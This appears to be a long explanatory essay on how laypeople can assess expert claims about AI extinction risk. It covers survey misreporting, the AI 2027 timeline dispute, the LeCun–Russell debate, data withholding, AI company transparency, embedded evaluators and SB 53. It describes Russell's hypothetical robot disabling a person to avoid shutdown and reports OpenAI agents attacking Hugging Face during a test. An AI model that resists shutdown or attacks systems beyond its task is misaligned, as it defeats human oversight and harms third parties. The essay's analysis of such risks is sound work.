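The claim that almost no experts worry about extinction is false for the 2023 respondents. For each of 11 possible problems, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, more than 30% of those asked thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a skeptic can accurately say that 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and that 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

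Skeptics can also quote a survey misleadingly. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that studies show experts' guesses are no better than the reader's, citing a passage in which Grace and colleagues admit that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters. That passage doesn't compare researchers with the public, and soon afterward the paper calls the researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses". Shendruk also reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science gave AI a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030, although the post quoted at the top of the essay reads "within the next decade". This error makes the danger sound closer but also makes the warning easier to ridicule. Since it could serve either side, it is more likely to be careless than deliberate.

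News headlines often replace a survey's verb with a stronger one. Improve the News' *Survey* reported that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level AI catastrophe. The figure comes from a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics. Of the 6,323 people in the target group, 327 responded. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The other 64% disagreed. A person can find a house fire plausible without fearing one. Nor does agreeing with the statement mean expecting extinction, since an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

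An accurate number can mislead in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports, citing Wikipedia, that AI researchers gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. The paper adds that individual estimates vary enormously. But the median was 5%, and the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. A reader who takes 14.4% as the typical answer will think the typical researcher's estimate was almost three times as high as it was.

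Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone includes a chart in which experts put the likelihood of "catastrophic harm" from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study of 272 experts that the chart draws on, defines a catastrophic outcome as something like a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A large enough cyberattack could meet that definition without killing anyone. A reader who sees the 21.5% in an article about extinction could easily mistake it for the chance that everyone dies within five years.

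Asking a chatbot is no substitute for looking up the survey. Kauk asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the researchers' range of 0% to 70%. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

Careful sources make mistakes too, so a single misstatement is only weak evidence against a source. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute once misreported its own LEAP survey. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. The institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after readers objected.

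A pattern of errors is more informative than a single error. If a careless writer's mistakes are equally likely to favor either side, the chance that five independent mistakes all favor the writer's own side is 1 in 32. A writer who always slants the figures would produce that pattern every time. The pattern doesn't prove lying, because sincere people also check figures that contradict their view more carefully than figures that support it. But it gives the reader a reason to look up that writer's next figure before believing it.

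### What an accurate sentence must contain

A sentence that reports expert opinion on AI extinction should give:

- who answered, and how the surveyors chose them;
- how many people answered that particular question, and what share of those invited took part;
- when they answered;
- the outcome, in the survey's own terms, including "or disempowerment" if the question had it;
- the time limit and any assumption that respondents had to make;
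- whether the number is a probability or a share of people;
- for a probability, whether it is the median or the mean, and how widely the answers varied;
- for a share of people, the threshold they met, such as "at least 10%".

For the main 2023 question, such a sentence might read: "In an October 2023 survey with a response rate of about 15%, 1,321 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues gave a median probability of 5% (mean 16%, with most answers between 0% and 70%) that future AI advances would at some point cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

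## Repeating refuted claims without answering critics

Someone who reports every survey correctly can still ignore what critics say about their own claims. Anderson calls the plainest form of this dialogic irrationality. Before accusing a source of it, a layperson should establish four things:

- the source has made a particular claim;
- a critic with relevant expertise has raised a specific objection to it;
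- the source knows about the objection;
- the source has since repeated the claim without replying, amending it or giving a reason for ignoring the objection.

Anderson illustrates the fault with an imaginary exchange. Someone who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist answers with the fossil ancestors of whales, starting with a four-legged hoofed animal. Over time the hind limbs shrink away, the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top and form a blowhole, and the teeth change. The denialist then repeats that there are no transitional fossils.

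A layperson who has never heard of these animals can see from the conversation that the denialist hasn't answered, although judging whether an answer is true takes some knowledge of fossils. Suppose the denialist had said instead that two of the animals were reptiles and so couldn't be ancestors of whales. This reply would be false, but it would give a reason why the fossils don't count, so Anderson would not accuse the denialist of dialogic irrationality.

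In 1998 and 1999, three climate scientists published a reconstruction of past temperatures that became known as the hockey stick for its steep recent rise. Two critics published objections in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors, but confirmed the substance of the results. One of the original scientists published new work that corrected the errors and used better data, and other researchers found the same recent warming by other methods. Anderson reports that some people went on calling the 1998 paper fraudulent as if none of this had happened, though a layperson could check all of it on Wikipedia.

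### Holding firm, falling silent and citing someone else

The reply about reptiles shows that a source can keep defending a claim without committing this fault. Scientists may defend a claim against any number of objections as long as they answer them, although bad answers may count against their expertise.

A scientist who goes silent after criticism should be judged differently from one who keeps repeating the claim. The toxicologist who ignored two laboratories' experiments on trout was at fault because she kept telling reporters and town councils that the old limit was safe. If she had stopped talking about the pesticide when the experiments came out, nobody could have known whether she had changed her mind, retired or never read them. A scientist who seems silent may also have replied where laypeople don't look. Goldman points out that experts often defend their views in detail only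 at conferences or in journals that novices never see, so a layperson should search for a reply before concluding that there wasn't one.

The toxicologist could also have relied on somebody else's rebuttal. If another scientist had published a paper showing that the laboratories' tanks held too little oxygen, she could have answered the objection by citing it whenever she gave the safe limit. A layperson would still want to check that the paper discusses the laboratories' experiments and that they haven't since answered it.

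Suppose that she has answered both laboratories, and an angler writes to her every week with another reason to think the river is poisoned. After the twentieth letter, she posts a notice that the letters repeat points she has already answered, links to her answers, and stops replying. She has given a reason, so she isn't at fault. Anderson doesn't expect scientists to answer every alternative theory, though they spend a lot of time refuting theories far outside the consensus. Anyone can dismiss their critics as cranks, but the excuse is more believable from someone who has already answered the best-qualified critics. It wouldn't justify ignoring a twenty-first letter that contained new measurements.

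### Replies from skilled advocates

The denialist in Anderson's example could have passed the test without knowing anything about fossils, by inventing the remark about reptiles. Levy makes this objection to all tests based on how experts argue. Such tests expose people who know little about an issue or argue badly, but a well-prepared industry advocate can always produce a rebuttal that convinces a layperson. Levy expects these advocates to seem more convincing than genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters, and thinks disputes over climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies.

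Goldman accepts part of this. A novice who judges experts by their arguments has to infer from an expert's performance that the expert has knowledge, and then from that knowledge that the conclusion is probably true. The first inference works only if knowledge is the best explanation of the performance, and coaching may explain it just as well. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanor is an especially poor guide to expertise where people pay a lot for a good demeanor, as they do in adversarial courts.

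Anderson's test avoids some of the difficulty because it ignores polish, so a halting reply passes as easily as a smooth one. But this also makes passing weak evidence of reliability. Suppose that 2% of reliable sources and 20% of unreliable ones repeat a claim without answering a serious objection. A novice who initially gives a source a 50% chance of being reliable should lower that to 9% after finding the fault, but raise it only to 55% after finding a reply. If unreliable sources learn to post some kind of reply, and only 4% of them still commit the fault, finding the fault lowers the probability only to 33%, and finding a reply leaves it at about 50%. The test therefore exposes crude cases, and fewer of them as advocates learn what laypeople look for.

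A novice can learn a little more from a reply by checking whether it describes the objection fairly and whether the source changed anything afterwards. An advocate can invent a rebuttal without hurting their own case, but admitting a serious error gives critics something to quote. Admitting a trivial error does much less harm to the advocate's case.

### Refuted claims and disputed ones

Anderson's term applies only to claims that others have refuted. A layperson can't judge whether the whale fossils refute the denialist, but can find out that paleontologists overwhelmingly think they do. On AI catastrophe, experts disagree about which objections succeed, so calling a claim refuted usually means taking a side. The conditions at the start of this section therefore require only a specific objection from a qualified critic. A source who ignores such an objection has avoided answering a critic,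 but the claim may still be true.

Some claims about AI have clear refutations. Anyone who still said, after the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, that AI could not solve a famous open problem in mathematics would be in the denialist's position. But no event can yet refute a claim about how a superhuman system would behave. Critics can show that one argument for the claim is bad, but other arguments might be better.

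### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. The group also published a model to forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon.

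That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal, raised a long list of objections. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, had checked the critique for factual errors, and he and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, soon replied in a comment. AI Futures Project published a full answer in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

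| Objection | Reply | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives too much weight to a curve that has little evidence behind it and always reaches infinity | The authors agreed that their case had been underdeveloped, and gave new arguments for the curve | They said they should have given it more weight than 45% |
| Run backwards, the model gives implausible figures for how much AI has sped up AI research | The authors found a bug in their code | The correction moved the median date about nine months later |
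| A widely shared graph didn't come from the model | The authors agreed and apologized | They published a revised graph that included the model's own results |
| The write-up implied that a curve fitted to benchmark scores fed into the calculation, but it didn't | The authors said the curve had informed their estimates, and agreed that this wasn't clear | They clarified the text |

On the disputed curve, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings take only

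4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong. The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is.

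titotal also thought an infinite time horizon made no sense, since it would mean doing a task that takes a human forever. Here the authors relied partly on an argument that METR had already published. If an AI can do every task that human experts can, however long the task takes them, with a success rate of at least 80%, then its 80% time horizon is infinite by definition. A novice may not be able to say who is right about the curve, but can see that the authors answered the objection and held firm.

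Lifland and Kokotajlo were slower to answer the objection about running the model backwards. titotal had calculated that the model made AI progress 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that the speedup seemed reasonable to them, but that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique and probably wouldn't, because it was mostly about the original version of the model, which Lifland had since updated. This part of the model turned out to contain the bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI multiplying the speed of research by 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. A novice who applied the test in June would have found no fault with Lifland and Kokotajlo, because they gave a reason for not answering, even though titotal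 had found their most consequential mistake there.

titotal admits to being no expert on AI and uses a pseudonym, which makes titotal hard to place on Anderson's ladder. But the authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, which is good evidence that titotal was qualified to raise at least some of the objections. The critique also said the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, but titotal withdrew the charge and apologized when the parameter turned up in a table.

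Both sides therefore pass the test, but they still disagree. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few small unprompted improvements, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project regards this as normal for a young field and argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal thinks that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little support, and showed that two different curves fit METR's 11 data points about equally well, although one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, attributes much of the disagreement to different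 views of how closely a model should match past data, and thinks titotal sometimes demands too much.

The group's forecasts have since moved later and then earlier. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median year for human-level AI was 2027 as of January 2025, 2028 as of that April and the end of 2029 as of that August. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

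The forecasters fixed the bug and have not simply repeated their original forecast, but other people could still repeat refuted claims. A supporter who knows about the bug does this by citing the original model's August 2027 date without mentioning the correction. So does a critic who knows that the bug was fixed but writes as if it wasn't.

### The 2019 debate on whether AI would seek power

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, that drive comes from the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, but AI did not evolve and has no such instinct.

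Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, objected in a public discussion on Facebook. He described a robot whose only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It will press the button however small *p* is, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power.

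Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell's point, so there is no doubt that LeCun knew about it. LeCun gave several answers:

- the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee;
- nobody competent would build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective;
- designers could add new safeguards if it behaved badly, much as laws restrain people;
- a second AI, built only to stop the first, would defeat it.

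The answer about safeguards changes the calculation, because if the robot loses *c* for disabling a person, it can expect 1 − *c* from pressing the button and will leave the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*. Russell's *Human Compatible*, published that October, argues that designers can't be relied on to think of everything a machine should avoid. It proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to let people switch them off.

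Russell's coffee robot refutes LeCun's claim if the claim is that a machine needs a survival instinct to resist being switched off. It doesn't refute the claim that the machines people actually build will be safe, because that depends on whether the safeguards work. LeCun's answers mostly defend this second claim, so a layperson could fairly say both that he replied and that the argument had moved from instincts to safeguards.

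Bengio later became much more worried. In 2023, he told the US Senate that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. This change in his view of how soon the danger might come doesn't settle whether LeCun's safeguards would work.

In 2019, LeCun answered Russell's coffee example, in which a robot disables people without wanting control for its own sake. He developed his answer in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposes a system driven partly by built-in objectives that training can't alter. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, he again called it a fallacy that an intelligent system would want to take control. Because he had already answered the example, repeating his view wasn't dialogic irrationality, though someone who read only the interview might think he was ignoring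 Russell.

To take the test further, a layperson would have to follow each side's argument one step further. LeCun's critics say that a machine pursuing its present objective has a reason to stop people from changing that objective, which is an objection to adding safeguards later. Russell's critics can ask why a second AI couldn't stop the first. A layperson can look for each man's reply, but only if someone has put the objection to that man.

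## Withholding data and methods

Critics can raise a specific objection only if they can see how a source reached its conclusion. titotal could find the flaw in the AI 2027 model because the AI Futures Project had published it. Suppose the toxicologist reports that 95% of her trout survived ten micrograms of pesticide per liter, and a colleague suspects her of leaving out the tanks where most of the fish died. The colleague could check this with the number of deaths in each tank, but not with the 95% alone. A resident of the town couldn't interpret those numbers but still benefits if the toxicologist shares them, because other toxicologists can then object. If none of them do, that is better evidence for her result than if they had never seen the numbers.

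Anderson counts a refusal to share data or methods against a scientist only if the scientist has no good reason for it. For example, medical records can identify patients, and a map of rare orchids can help thieves. A layperson can ask whether the stated reason covers everything the scientist is withholding, and whether the scientist has offered qualified people some other way to check the work. A hospital can protect its patients by removing their names from the records or by letting another team analyze the records on the hospital's own computers, so privacy alone doesn't explain a refusal to do either.

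### What a refusal indicates

The most direct evidence that refusing to share data is a bad sign comes from psychology. In 2005 Jelte Wicherts and others requested the data behind 141 recent papers. All the authors had signed a statement promising to share data with colleagues who wanted to verify their results, but 73% did not share any. *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) followed up 49 of these papers, from two journals. Authors had shared data for 21 of them. In the other 28 cases, 13 authors never replied, three said they had lost the data or had no time, and 12 promised to send it but had not done so six years later. None of the 28 cited ethics, ownership of the data or an unfinished project, so the study comes close to measuring refusal without good reason.

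Wicherts and colleagues then used other numbers in the papers to recalculate their p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a p-value just below that threshold is weak evidence.

| | Authors shared data | Authors didn't share |
|---|---|---|
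| Papers | 21 | 28 |
| Results reported as significant | 561 | 587 |
| P-values that didn't match the other numbers | 13 | 36 |
| Papers with a result wrongly called significant | 0 | 7 |
| Share of p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 | 9.1% | 16.7% |

In 47 of the 49 mismatches, the error made the result look stronger than it was.

These figures could mean that authors refuse to share data because they fear exposure, but Wicherts and colleagues point out that carelessness could also explain them. People who keep their files in order make fewer mistakes and can find their data when asked. A layperson doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because under both, a paper is more likely to contain errors if its authors won't share the data.

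A refusal to share data is still weak evidence about any one paper. Seven of the 49 papers, or 14%, wrongly called a result significant, as did seven of the 28 whose authors withheld data, or 25%. Someone who learned of a refusal should therefore have raised their estimate of the chance of such an error from 14% to 25%, and three-quarters of the authors who refused had not made one. These percentages are rough because only seven papers had such an error. The recalculation also caught only errors that showed in the printed text.

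Laypeople seldom hear about refusals to share data, because scientists usually ask one another for it in private emails. Scientists sometimes have a good reason to withhold information. Wicherts and colleagues, for example, had to withhold the names of the authors who refused, on ethical grounds, but they offered the list to anyone who wanted to verify the analysis.

### The hockey stick and the PACE trial

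Scientists sometimes refuse to share data or code because they distrust the people asking. After Stephen McIntyre, a former mining consultant, and the economist Ross McKitrick criticized the hockey-stick reconstruction in 2003, McIntyre asked for the computer code behind it. Michael Mann, the reconstruction's lead author, refused to release the full code and told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that doing so would be giving in to intimidation. That June, Joe Barton, a Republican committee chairman in the US House of Representatives, demanded code, data and funding records from Mann and his two co-authors. Mann posted the code that summer.

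The National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the work in 2006 had high confidence that the late 20th century was the warmest period in 400 years. It was less sure about the 600 years before that, but found Mann's conclusion about them plausible. It also said researchers in the field should give full access to their data and explain their methods clearly. The next year Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann rebuilt the reconstruction, published their own code and got nearly the same curve. At least by the committee's standard, Mann had been wrong to hold back his code, but the recent warming in his graph was real.

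The PACE trial tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome on 641 patients. Its investigators, established British researchers, published the main results in *The Lancet* in 2011. In 2013 they reported that 22% of patients had recovered after either cognitive behavioral therapy or a program of gradually increasing exercise, compared with 7% after specialist medical care alone. Patients objected that the investigators had loosened their definition of recovery after the trial began. One patient, Alem Matthees, asked Queen Mary University of London for anonymized data in 2014.

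The university refused, citing patient confidentiality and the risk that activists might misuse the data, among other reasons. Britain's Information Commissioner ordered it to release the data, and in 2016 a tribunal rejected the university's appeal because it thought the university had grossly exaggerated the threat from activists. Carolyn Wilshire, Matthees and others then applied the original definition of recovery. They counted 7% of patients as recovered after cognitive behavioral therapy, 4% after the exercise program and 3% after medical care alone, differences small enough to be due to chance. The investigators replied that they had changed the definition before they analyzed the results, and that the original was too strict.

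In both disputes, mainstream scientists refused requests from people they regarded as hostile. A layperson could not have relied on the critics' character, which would have favored the scientists both times, or on the refusal, which would have favored the critics both times. Waiting until other people had analyzed the data was more useful, though it took three to four years for the hockey stick and about five for PACE.

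### John's case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can destroy trust that people were right to have. By John's account, a layperson who learns something from scientists assumes that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists' claims to meet scientific standards, and that claims that meet those standards deserve belief. Laypeople judge whether the institutions work partly by comparing what scientists do with an idea of how science should work, and that idea is often false. Someone who thinks real scientists never argue about which data to use will lose confidence when they see such an argument, even if it is an ordinary part of good research. John concludes that scientists have no general duty to be open with the public.

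John's main example is the November 2009 release of thousands of emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". "Trick" meant a clever method, and the decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements that had stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960. Many readers took the email as a confession of fraud.

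An inquiry into the emails, led by Muir Russell, found in 2010 that the scientists' honesty and rigor were not in doubt. But it found that the graph on the cover of a 1999 report was misleading because nothing on it explained how they had treated the tree-ring data.

Anderson's test is whether other experts can check the work, and John's argument doesn't undermine it. A scientist can give colleagues the data without publishing every email. Experts also won't mistake ordinary research for fraud, so the risk of misunderstanding is no reason to refuse them access. Anyone with bad results to hide could offer the same excuse. John's argument is a better reason for laypeople to be careful with leaks. An embarrassing message from inside an AI company may show misconduct or just how such research normally goes.

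### What AI companies keep to themselves

Companies that build advanced AI have reasons for secrecy that a university psychologist lacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Companies also hold their customers' private conversations. Each reason justifies withholding different things:

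- Commercial secrecy protects the company. It can justify keeping a training method from rivals, but not from an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement.
- Security protects the public. It can justify withholding working instructions for a cyberattack, but the company can usually still publish how often its model succeeded.
- Privacy protects customers. It can justify withholding the text of conversations, but seldom the total number that involved some kind of harm.

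A company that says it can't publish the size of its training run because of safety is probably giving the wrong reason.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use.

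Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria, and it also covered some companies for the first time. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its score was among the highest.

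A high score isn't a direct sign of honesty either. The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses, whose buyers may ask more questions, and companies score higher on the index if they fill in a report. The index also measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This gap matters especially to anyone who relies on benchmark scores, since a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data.

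Companies also decide which of their findings to publish. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously, told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and researchers avoided some projects because they expected the company to block publication. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, the published record could mislead even if every paper in it were true. For example, if a company got ten reassuring safety results and ten worrying ones, but published only four of the worrying ones along with all the reassuring ones, 71% of the published results would be reassuring, compared with half of all its results.

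### When nearly everyone withholds

Refusing to share data distinguishes AI companies from each other much less than it distinguished psychology papers, because many psychology authors did share. Suppose that 80% of reliable company sources and 90% of unreliable ones withhold data that outsiders would need. The likelihood ratio is 80/90, so a novice who began at even odds should lower the probability that a secretive company is reliable only to 80/170, or about 47%. Sharing would be stronger evidence, since only 20% of reliable sources and 10% of unreliable ones would do it, and it would raise the probability to 67%.

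Besides lowering the novice's confidence by those three percentage points, the secrecy prevents checks that could have raised it. Suppose outside experts, given the data, would confirm the claims of 90% of reliable companies and 20% of unreliable ones. Their confirmation would raise the novice's confidence from 47% to 80%. Without the data, they can't confirm anything, and the novice's confidence stays at 47%. A novice can therefore decline to rely on a company's claim without thinking the company is dishonest.

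### What outsiders could work out about Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. Skeptics suspected hype. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate.

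Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence on Anthropic's claim of a leap in finding software flaws and in exploiting known ones. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. Some people who had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were comparing it with an earlier version of the model, also called Mythos Preview.

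Epoch AI could not settle how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding software flaws. Among 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they might have found more flaws by searching harder, and older models might have done as well with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

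Someone with access to the restricted model could have compared it with an older one using the same software and budget. Epoch AI had to rely on tests that other people had chosen to run, and several of those people worked for AI companies. Epoch AI still helped laypeople more than the skeptics or the announcement did, because it separated the claim the evidence supported from the one the evidence left open.

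*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that companies rarely share such data and discloses that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). In a discussion of the news on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov halved an estimate for one line of Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000.

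The estimators worked backwards from prices and hardware because nobody would give them the number. They were not dishonest or careless, but people who lack the same fact can easily make the same mistake. Agreement among several estimators was therefore weaker evidence than a layperson might have thought.

Kaplan's statement has limits too. It covers only "most" models, so the largest could have used more training compute, as Nesov pointed out, and nobody outside Anthropic can verify it from what the company has published. Anthropic had reasons both to withhold the information and to disclose it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the disclosure would help competitors. But the disclosure also makes the newly listed company look more efficient than its rivals.

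### Outside evaluators and who chooses them

If a company can't publish its evidence, it can let outside experts examine it in private and publish their conclusions. Since October 2026, a team from METR has had much the same access to Anthropic's systems as an employee. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with desks and equipment in the company's offices. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive ones.

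This kind of access matters because testing only the finished model misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and that much of the danger depends on how well the staff monitor it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, well before the stage at which outsiders used to see a model. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would get work if companies took its advice, but anyone can check when the attack happened.

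How much an evaluation is worth depends on its terms, and a layperson can often look these up. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) provides a standard for comparison. More than 100 people signed it, including Hinton and Narayanan, who disagree about catastrophe. Its main conditions are that:

- the company does not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it;
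- no payment depends on the findings;
- the evaluator publishes its methods, its findings and the kind of access it had;
- the company can remove material only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy;
- the company cannot retaliate over an unflattering report, and the evaluator's funding doesn't depend on pleasing it;
- the evaluator can see what the company's own senior risk assessors see.

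Some of the signers work for evaluators such as METR, so they helped write the standard by which others will judge them. Even so, the conditions are strict enough that existing arrangements fall short of them. For example, Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm that formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to sell Claude-based services to its clients. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors chosen but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

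In all these cases the company picked its own evaluator. An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, shows why this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Guerrero's proposal to draw experts' names at random would take the same choice away from AI companies.

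Government testers don't need the company's money. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model succeeded at one of these in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded at it. This is better evidence for a layperson than Anthropic's announcement, since the institute had no product to sell. But the company had to agree to the tests, and a government may have its own reasons to please an AI company or to alarm the public about one.

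### Disclosure laws

A law can require disclosure from companies that wouldn't volunteer it. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where it is worst. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may remove trade secrets or material that would endanger the public, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. This helps a layperson apply Anderson's test, because they can see that the company has withheld something and read its reason.

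The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a company's published claims somewhat more credible than a blog post. But few people outside the company can tell whether a statement is false, so enforcement depends heavily on employees who come forward and on evaluators with access.

SB 53 covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and companies usually keep the number they used secret. According to IT之家, McCandlish warned that this threshold can miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would bring in more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors'.

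## Peer review and the openness practices used in its place

SB 53 requires AI companies to publish their safety plans, but nobody has to approve those plans first. A scientific journal, by contrast, has papers reviewed before deciding whether to publish them. An editor sends each paper to experts on its subject, usually at least two, who recommend publishing it, rejecting it or asking for changes. Authors normally don't learn who the reviewers are, so reviewers can criticize a powerful colleague without fear of retaliation. In many fields the reviewers don't learn who wrote the paper either.

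Anderson counts it against scientists if they don't submit their research to peer review. People with weak results have more reason to avoid it. Suppose that 5% of reliable medical researchers and 40% of unreliable ones promote a major finding without ever sending it to a journal. A novice who gave even odds that a researcher was reliable, then learned that the researcher had done this, should lower those odds to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

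Passing peer review is less informative, because journals publish many errors, including the wrong p-values that Wicherts and colleagues found. The economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna found that reviewers' opinions at four economics journals help predict which papers other researchers will cite. But researchers may cite a paper because they find it useful, even if its conclusions are wrong.

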